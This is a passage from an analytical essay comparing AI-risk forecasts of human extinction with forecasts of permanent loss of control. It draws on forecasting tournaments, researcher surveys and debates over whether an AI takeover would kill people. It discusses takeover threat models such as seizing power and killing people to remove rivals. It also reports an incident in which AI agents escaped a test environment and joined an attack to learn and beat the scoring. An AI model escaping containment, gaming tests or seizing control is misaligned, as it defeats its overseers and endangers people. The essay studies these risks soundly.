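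### Thirty-eight reasons for optimism

Individual statements can't show which reasons are common. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort many of them under headings such as "Something Else Takes Priority", but they set out to classify skeptics by the mistakes they make, so their survey isn't neutral. Koçak and colleagues (December 2025, revised September 2026) tried to describe both sides' reasoning without judging who was right.

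They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, which he released between 2018 and March 2026. These are interviews, so most of the people whose arguments the study compares never debated each other. The researchers processed them in several steps:

1. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. A third model checked the summaries against the transcript and combined them.
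2. The models identified each guest's conclusions and the premises that led to them, including premises the guest had left unstated. They labeled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by other guests, and looked for the premises on which the two sides contradicted each other.
4. They grouped arguments that relied on the same causal mechanism.

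Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the models' summaries, so they could not have caught anything the summaries left out.

The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements between the two sides concerned forecasts or causes, and about 11% concerned values. The optimistic arguments relied on 38 mechanisms, seven of which are in the table. The last column covers whether each would also be a reason to doubt permanent disempowerment, a question Koçak and colleagues did not consider.

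| Reason for optimism | Guests who gave it | Does it also count against permanent disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | Yes |
| The danger comes from people misusing AI, which has no will of its own | 8 | Yes, at least against an AI takeover |
| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate or to preserve itself | 5 | Yes, at least against an AI takeover |
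| Advanced AI would help people avoid other existential threats | 5 | Only partly, since AI could save people and still take charge |
| Other catastrophic threats are more credible | 5 | Yes |
| AI would be curious about people or indifferent to them, and might preserve them | 3 | Hardly, since people could survive without having any say |
| AI needs human infrastructure, and killing the whole species is extremely hard | 1 | Hardly, since AI could control people while depending on them |

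The last of these is the only one of the 32 mechanisms that rests on how hard it is to kill everyone, and only one guest gave it. That guest argued that powerful AI would still depend on human infrastructure, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. Four other guests were optimistic because, they argued, machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died.

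The difficulty of killing everyone is central to Marcus's doubts, but it hardly features in the arguments of the optimistic guests on Fridman's podcast. Most of these guests could give the same reasons if asked about permanent disempowerment. They are a select group, though, and some of them spoke as long ago as 2018, so a guest who saw no path to superintelligence then might see one now.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

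Skeptics' public statements respond to whatever claim is in the news. The title of Marcus's reply to Coxon denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030, because Coxon had suggested that it might. If Coxon had warned that people would lose control of their governments by 2050, some of the same critics might have agreed with him, and others might have called that absurd too. Published skeptics may also be unusually good at giving reasons, because people who find the whole subject ridiculous are unlikely to write essays explaining why.

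The reasons people give may also differ from what makes the conclusion seem absurd to them. Koçak and colleagues note that the reasoning people express need not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. Shariatmadari points out that we have "every incentive to disbelieve" arguments that we are all going to die. Someone who rejects extinction because it is frightening might say that people are too scattered to kill, then find a different objection when asked about permanent disempowerment. Someone else might say that machines have no desires, when what struck her as silly was the idea of eight billion people dying. She might find permanent disempowerment quite believable, but we could learn this only by asking her about both outcomes and comparing her answers.

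## Do forecasters disagree less when the outcome is wider than extinction?

Researchers have asked forecasters how likely AI is to kill everyone and, separately, how likely it is to kill a large share of people. If skeptics mainly doubt that the last survivors would die, they should disagree with other forecasters much less on the second question.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked both questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

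The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining and catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the median forecasts for both in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| What AI causes by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 points |
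| Catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years) | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 points |

The experts' forecast is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 5.6 times for catastrophe, so the ratio shrinks by about 29%, but the difference in percentage points grows almost fourfold. For rare events the ratio is usually the better measure of disagreement, because someone who moves from 0.1% to 1% has changed her mind a great deal despite moving less than one point. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many deaths to expect.

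We can split a forecast of extinction into the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, kills nearly everyone. The experts' 3% is a quarter of their 12%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 18% of their 2.13%. The experts therefore put the chance of a catastrophe 5.6 times as high as the superforecasters did, but the chance that a catastrophe kills nearly everyone only 1.4 times as high. These figures are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other, and because an extinction that took many decades might never kill 10% of people in five years. Still, they suggest that the two groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and that both thought most catastrophes would not end in extinction.

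### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study, an adversarial collaboration in which the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had each put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results describe these two groups rather than forecasters in general.

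Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also held a video call with someone from the other camp, and each tried to summarize the other's view. They looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk.

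The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this term more narrowly than Bostrom or Ord, as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, the most worried skeptic gave an estimate of 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

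Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously. Another lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% without becoming more confident that people would stay in control. This participant had given more weight to an AI takeover in which people do not die out immediately, and tentatively put the chance of that outcome at 10%.

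### Why the skeptics were skeptical

Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of the disagreement:

1. how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant way;
2. how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
3. whether killing every human being would remain difficult for an advanced AI system;
4. how well society will respond to the danger.

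Only the third is specifically about extinction. One skeptic, whom the study calls James, said that trying to kill everyone would take a long time. Another, Blake, pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but nobody would bother to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. He described the death of 60% of humanity as a far lower bar than extinction. Flint, also a skeptic, asked why an AI system would be relentlessly hostile when it might settle for "subjugation or even uneven cooperation". Flint's argument gives a reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but it makes permanent disempowerment sound more likely.

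The skeptics' other arguments mostly apply to both outcomes. Three of them said their biggest disagreement with the other camp was that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI could cause extinction, and a long chain of events is improbable. A concerned participant argued the reverse, that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Loss of control requires fewer steps than extinction, because it doesn't require finding and killing every survivor, but someone who doubts the earlier steps will doubt both outcomes.

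The skeptics also tended to expect the world to change slowly and people to notice dangerous behavior and respond to it. They accepted that an AI system could have a dangerous goal, but saw no strong reason to think dangerous goals were more likely than the many harmless ones. They distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and said they would rather see a dangerous ability demonstrated. The concerned participants replied that past experience is a poor guide to something as new as a machine more capable than people. They also had a precedent, since the arrival of humans on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals.

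### Counting deaths and misery

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The ratio between the camps' medians fell from about 167 in their final forecasts of existential catastrophe to 32 on this question. Because that is still a very large gap, the researchers conclude that the camps disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

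If we split the ratio as before, disagreement about whether most people would die accounts for a factor of 32, and disagreement about whether the rest would die or never recover accounts for a factor of about five. In the tournament, the second factor was only 1.4. The organizers chose skeptics who had very low forecasts of extinction, which may explain part of this difference, because people chosen for an extreme answer to one question will usually be less extreme on a related one.

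The next table gives the median forecasts from a survey about a wider range of outcomes, which one participant suggested. The ratios come from unrounded figures, so they do not always match the percentages shown. Low well-being means the middle-ranked country scores below 4 out of 10 on a measure of how people rate their own lives. Bolivia, the middle-ranked country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.

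| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 though neither people nor AI intended it | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18 |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population by more than half by 2100, without extinction | 1% | 5% | 5 |
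| Low well-being by 2100, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Low well-being by 2100, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Any of these by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of these within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The two camps' probabilities that AI will deliberately kill everyone this century differ by a factor of 800. Their probabilities that any of these bad outcomes will happen this century differ by less than a factor of five, and the camps almost agree about the next thousand years. These figures don't by themselves show that skeptics reject extinction but accept nearly everything else.

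But the two camps were worried about different things. For the skeptics, the three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06% and the two kinds of misery to 6.5%, so misery accounts for most of their 7.6%. More than half of that 6.5% comes from people misusing AI, for example to build a global surveillance state. For the concerned participants, extinction adds up to 15.5% and misery to only 3%. These sums are approximate because medians need not add up exactly, but the differences are large enough to show the pattern. Much of the apparent agreement comes from combining extinction with misery, which the skeptics considered more likely than the concerned participants did.

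The near-agreement also depends on the forecasts covering a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 7.6% chance of one of these outcomes before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned participants gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods. Two people who both think something may happen eventually will give similar forecasts over a long enough period, even if one expects it in twenty years and the other in five hundred. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that most evidence about forecasters' accuracy comes from questions resolved within two years.

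### Who would be in charge?

None of these forecasts measures loss of control. Permanent AI rule over eight billion people and a booming economy would not count as an existential catastrophe in this study, because the population and the economy would both be far too large. The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but they could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether an unrecoverable dystopia had begun or humanity's potential had been destroyed. Their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse covered enough of what mattered. But at least one reader who expects AI takeover thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he foresaw.

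The survey of wider outcomes did not fill this gap, because it classified outcomes by how many people would be alive and how they would feel, not by who would decide what happened to them. Permanent AI rule would have counted as a good outcome if most people survived and their well-being was high, while a miserable surveillance state run by humans would have counted as a bad one.

In their one question about control, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. Three skeptics answered "never", which suggests they thought displacement was less than 50% likely ever to happen.

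These dates are 405 years apart even though both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The skeptics put a 90% chance on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the concerned participants put it at 88%. But the skeptics thought people would still be needed for many important tasks, and that machines would take longer to master physical work than mental work. Some doubted there was enough suitable training data for AI to compete with people at everything. The skeptics also thought it quite possible that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, because it cost too much or societies decided against it. The median skeptic put the chance of this at about 20%, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

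The answers about control are dates and the answers about extinction are probabilities, so we cannot compare them directly. Suppose a skeptic thinks displacement has an even chance of happening by 2450, and that the risk is the same every year from 2023 onward. She would then put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about 12%. On the same assumption, someone whose date is 2045 would put it at about 91%. The second figure is less than eight times the first, compared with a ratio of 167 for existential catastrophe. The skeptic would also think AI was about a hundred times as likely to displace people by 2100 as to cause an existential catastrophe by then. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the study said that the risk was constant, and a skeptic who expected slow change might put nearly all of it after 2100. To find out whether the two camps are closer together on control, the institute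 would have to ask them for the probability of displacement by 2100.

Displacement also need not be bad. One skeptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power "of course", and that in most situations it would be upsetting if it did not. This skeptic expected such an AI to learn human values from its human training data. A reader of the study complained that the question might also cover people who follow AI advisers that really do act on their behalf, or people who gradually merge with machines. The question also did not specify whether displacement would be permanent. Although it is close to a question about permanent loss of control, a skeptic who answered 2450 may have been thinking of a future she would welcome.

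### What does the 0.12% mean?

People often quote the skeptics' 0.12% as superforecasters' estimate of "p(doom)". A participant in the study objected in an online discussion that this misreads the figure, because the question concerned literal human extinction. The participant added that many of the skeptics took AI very seriously but did not think extinction was likely. The participant's own p(doom) was 20–30%, with extinction below 5%. The rest included outcomes in which people survive, perhaps even with pleasant lives, but lose power over their future.

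The comment is slightly wrong about the question, which also covered unrecoverable collapse. But this barely affects its main point, because the definition still excluded permanent disempowerment with a large surviving population. The 0.12% figure comes from skeptics whom the study recruited for their low forecasts, so it doesn't represent superforecasters in general, even on existential catastrophe. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction alone a 0.38% chance.

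These forecasts are also more than three years old. The study began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the participant who objected to the 0.12% guessed that the skeptics would give a higher p(doom) now. Some of the skeptics had said they would change their minds if independent testers concluded by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, while the concerned camp gave it 25%. If it happened, the skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

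The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face is relevant to this crux but does not settle it. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it. Skeptics who asked for demonstrations instead of theory now have one example of AI agents exceeding their limits, though not of agents that nobody could shut down.

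### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at major AI conferences about the future of their field, and 2,778 took part in 2023. Respondents to its best-known question give a single probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so we can't tell from their answers whether they fear extinction or loss of control.

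AI Impacts used three versions of the question, and no respondent saw more than one.

| What might cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

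Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks that AI would kill everyone if it took control, and puts nearly all of the 10% on extinction. The other thinks that AI systems would almost certainly keep people alive, and puts nearly all of it on disempowerment. Their answers are identical even though they disagree about whether people would survive an AI takeover. An answer of 10% only sets an upper limit on the probability of each outcome. Some respondents may also have wondered how bad disempowerment would have to be to count as "similarly" severe.

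The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because any extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances. It should therefore not get a higher probability, yet its median was twice as high in both years. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that mentioning loss of control makes a disaster easier to imagine and so raises people's estimates.

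Wording can matter much more than this. The organizers of the 2022 tournament found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower if people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are more used to working with numbers. But if even a small part of this effect applies to them, comparing one survey's figure for extinction with another's figure for disempowerment would be of very little use.

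Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the 2023 question. Other critics complain that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the distant future. AI Impacts accepts that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. These points don't show that the estimates are too high, and they would apply equally to a survey that produced low ones.

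AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% the year before, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined all three versions, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. The organizers invited 19,874 people, of whom about one in ten replied, and analyzed 1,580 responses. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey recruits.

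The question still combined the two outcomes, so Portfolio warns readers not to take the figure as the probability of extinction. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the survey cannot show which outcome the researchers now thought more likely than before.

### Have newer panels separated the outcomes?

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included the 2022 tournament's threshold for catastrophe, more than 10% of people dead within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

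The published highlights do not give the superforecasters' figures for this catastrophe, so we can't tell from them whether the 2022 gap has closed. They do give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70% and the median expert at 62%, so superforecasters are not generally reluctant to predict that AI will do harm. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The same reasoning could apply to an AI takeover if smaller attempts came first, but it applies less well to gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an obvious disaster.

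Another large study from 2026, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses a different kind of threshold. Researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, and the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable intangible harm to civilization. An expert who expected an expensive series of cyberattacks could therefore give a high answer without expecting anyone to die or lose control.

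In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who had signed up for a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question again combined the two outcomes, although few people know the difference between them better than this group. The respondents had chosen to work on such risks, so we would expect their estimates to be high.

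Individual researchers have given separate figures for extinction. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania reports that the interviewers found participants through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could hold that view out of fear of extinction, loss of control or something much less drastic.

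Polls of the general public have come closer to separating the outcomes. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov carried out for Yahoo News in October 2025. It found that 53% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 63% gave the same answer about AI advancing beyond human control. So at least one adult in ten thought loss of control was likely but did not think humanity's destruction was. Most people gave similar answers to both questions, though, and neither question matches the outcomes exactly. "Destroy humanity" might mean less than killing everyone, and people who lose control of AI might later regain it.

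## If people lost control for good, would they die out too?

Someone who is sure that AI will not kill everyone may believe that AI systems will never take control, or that they could take control but would let people live. Either belief justifies a low forecast of extinction, so we cannot tell from the forecast alone whether she expects people to stay in charge. We also need to know how likely she thinks people are to die out if they lose control for good.

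People who work on AI risk disagree widely about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that it would. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. These estimates rest on arguments rather than observation, because nobody has ever observed an AI takeover.

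### Why extinction might follow

In its reply to RAND's study of how AI could kill everyone, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The Observatory concludes that an AI system could take control while killing far fewer people than extinction requires. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

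The Dutch surrender is better evidence about control than about extinction. The occupiers wanted the population's labor and industry and did not try to kill everyone, but they murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. Their control made the killing possible, and their aims determined whom they killed. The occupation ended after five years because armies came from outside, and there would be no outside army if people lost control everywhere.

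An AI system might kill people even if it were not hostile to them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines a system that is completely indifferent to human beings and collects energy and materials for some other purpose. Plants, animals and people all contain energy that it could use. The rest of the solar system contains far more, but the AI could take both, as long as it got more energy from the Earth's living things than it spent collecting it.

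It could also destroy the conditions people need to live. If machines surrounded the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of Soares's argument, thinks the by-products of very rapid industrial growth are a more plausible danger. Greenblatt mentions industry on a scale that boils the oceans. People would then die out because they had lost their habitat, as many species have because of us.

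Soares's other reason is that people who had built one superintelligent system might build another, which could become a rival. He thinks it would be easier for the first system to kill people than to watch them forever. People might also be a threat during the takeover. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI system to kill more people than a stronger one, because it would have more trouble taking control without killing them.

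Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. In an online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI system might not. Greenblatt answered that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals and need few citizens, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless. One critic thought the new rulers in these countries fear sanctions if they kill too many people. An AI system that already controlled mines, power stations and factories would have little reason to fear sanctions. But it might avoid a massacre early on, since an open attack could provoke a response before it was strong enough to win.

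An AI system in permanent control could take as long as it needed to reach the last survivors. Suppose that people under AI rule had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year. They would have about a 90% chance of surviving the first century, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The danger grows much less over time if the system's goals never change. If there is a 50% chance that the system will always have the goal of keeping people alive and be able to protect them, the chance of extinction can never rise above 50%. Such a system might also protect people from asteroids and from one another.

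### What would it cost to keep people alive?

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. The gain would come mainly from expanding into space sooner, because distant galaxies are moving away from us and some pass out of reach forever while a civilization waits to set out. But Christiano thinks keeping the Earth habitable would delay the expansion by something more like a month than a year.

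Greenblatt also expects a delay, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. He suggests that AI systems could build up industry at full speed until they were able to make shelters, move people into them, and then finish the build-up. This would save people but not the oceans or forests. Sparing the whole planet would take longer, though he thinks it would still take less than a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually own. They could save even more by uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the copies on computers.

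Guarding people would also take few resources. One participant in the debate under Soares's essay suggested that an advanced AI civilization could give every human several superintelligent police officers, using little more than the resources needed to keep that human alive. If this is right, only AI systems that are still fairly weak would have a strong reason to kill people for fear of a rival.

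Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not have a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the sun. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he would still have to want to give it away, and he does not send it to everyone who would like to have it.

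Yudkowsky was answering people who believe that AI systems will leave us alone simply because space is so big. Greenblatt does not believe this, and he agrees that AI systems with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. But he and Christiano argue that a very weak motive to keep people alive would be enough, because the AI systems would have so little reason not to.

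Sparing humans could set an AI system back much more if it were at war with other AI systems. A two-day delay would hardly matter to a single system that already ruled everything, but it might make one of several rivals lose the war. Christiano considers such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He is more confident than Christiano that people would die, but his view relies less on the danger of war between AI systems.

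### Would AI systems care a little about people?

Most human societies would spend a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of things. Christiano estimates that this share comes to about $100 a year for humanity as a whole, and he thinks people would willingly pay far more to preserve the environment or to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and he sees no good reason to be confident that they would care nothing for the civilization that created them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* compares the kindness he has in mind to the way people are somewhat nice to animals.

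That comparison is only partly reassuring, because people have protected some animals and wiped out others they could have saved with little effort. Greenblatt concedes that people and organizations hardly ever manage to act on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. He thinks AI systems in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better at it.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI system that cared slightly about humans would care in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, they point out that even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI system that liked having humans around might likewise change us to suit it better. Or it might value all animals about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber us. They present these as illustrations,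 not predictions. They argue that for people to flourish, the system has to want flourishing people in particular, not just something similar.

Soares explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking why training might miss this target. The host's example is evolution, which gave people a taste for food that helped their ancestors survive. People now use their intelligence to make delicious food that damages their health. Similarly, developers might train an AI system to help people and end up with one whose goal only resembles helping them.

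Another objection is that caring "a little" about people may not be enough to save them. A billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous, perhaps a whole galaxy. One of Greenblatt's critics compared the choice to buying fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples, unless you want variety. Similarly, an AI system might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, yet still prefer an extra galaxy to people.

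Greenblatt replied that he meant a different attitude, the belief that beings who already exist have some claim to be left alone. Most people share it, and would not kill everyone on Earth in exchange for a galaxy even if they thought the galaxy could do a great deal of good. An AI system with this attitude would give up a small share of its resources however rich it became. His critics doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and neither side can yet show whether developers would build such a system.

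### Would they gain anything by it?

An AI system might keep people alive because they are useful to it. Some people base this hope on the economic principle of comparative advantage. A country that is better at producing everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one, because each can specialize in what it does relatively well.

Yudkowsky points out that this principle assumes both countries will go on existing. Suppose a field can feed a person whose work is worth $10 a day to an AI system, while machines on the same field could do work worth $50. The system gains by trading with the person if it cannot take the field, but it gains more by taking the field if it can. Horses could still pull carts after people invented the car, but it no longer paid to feed so many of them. Soares adds that we still have horses because some people enjoy having them around, which brings us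 back to whether AI systems would care about us.

Greenblatt has a stranger kind of trade in mind, in which AI systems spreading through space might meet aliens who would offer something in exchange for humanity's survival. The AI systems might even act on a bargain with beings they could never contact, if each side could work out what the other would do in return. Philosophers call this acausal trade. When a critic asked how much of his optimism depended on trade, Greenblatt guessed about 60%, with the rest coming from the AI systems' own concern for people. A skeptic who adopted his 25% would therefore be relying heavily on these trades, which she might find at least as hard to believe in as extinction.

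Critics also asked why the highest bidder would want humans to go on living as they do now. Some bidders might prefer to keep humans in a zoo, or to buy stored copies of people, which the AI system could sell to several buyers.

*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, appeals to caution instead. An AI system about to turn whole planets into computers can expect to learn much more than it knows now, and it might later regret having destroyed humanity. Perhaps it could bring people back, but this might take more resources than sparing them, and the revived people would trust it much less. I find this a better reason to preserve a record of humanity than to keep eight billion people alive. A system that wanted only to keep its options open might settle for stored copies and samples of DNA.

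### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but they show how he reached his 25%. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for the motive being strong, or for the systems not wanting rapid industrial growth. This leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes.

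| Cause of death after an AI takeover | Greenblatt's chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes the Earth uninhabitable or uses it up | 15% |
| AI systems want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Killing people helps AI systems to gain or keep power | 5%, if industrial growth has not already killed everyone |
| Any of these | about 25% |

He expects about 35% of people to die, on average, in the cases where humanity survives. Over all cases, he therefore expects about half of the people now living to die. Later, in the discussion of the notes, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35% and the chance that it causes something close to extinction to about 25%.

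In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover and an 11% chance that a takeover would happen and kill most people within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Together, these estimates imply an even chance of mass death if AI took over. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, which would leave up to four billion survivors, so his estimate for extinction could be much lower. He warned that these numbers were rough guesses that changed from day to day.

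Levin, responding to Greenblatt's notes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, is gloomier and expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. Levin's worst category combines extinction with outcomes in which AI systems keep a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo, so the 89% is not a probability of extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no probability in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that everyone dies. They compare their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would stop to mention that. Soares was more cautious in his exchange with Christiano, where he said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. He had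 thought little about such possibilities because he cared more about what would happen to the rest of the universe.

One of Soares's critics objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic argued that if the chance of death is nearer 50% than 99%, telling people they will almost certainly die is misleading, even if both figures are horrifying. Soares denied this, saying that nearly every future he could foresee for humanity involved something he would call death.

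Some of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares does not think humanity survives if an AI system replaces us with an improved imitation of humanity. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agree to become uploads, and as dead if someone uploads them against their considered wishes. If AI systems scanned everyone's brain without asking and ran the copies in a pleasant simulation, researchers could agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct.

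These estimates also cover only AI takeovers. Greenblatt excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by making deals with people and largely honoring those deals. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems might have less reason to attack anyone, but people could still starve if automated companies outbid them for farmland and energy. If 60% of permanent losses of control were takeovers with a 25% chance of extinction, and the other 40% were gradual with a 5% chance, the overall chance of extinction after a permanent loss of control would be 17%.

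### From extinction to loss of control

Let E stand for extinction and L for permanent loss of control. People can die out after losing control or without losing it, so

P(E) = P(L) × P(E given L) + P(not L) × P(E given not L).

The last part of the sum covers cases such as a war in which people use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. It cannot be less than zero, so

P(E) ≥ P(L) × P(E given L).

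If P(E given L) is greater than zero, we can divide both sides by it:

P(L) ≤ P(E) ÷ P(E given L).

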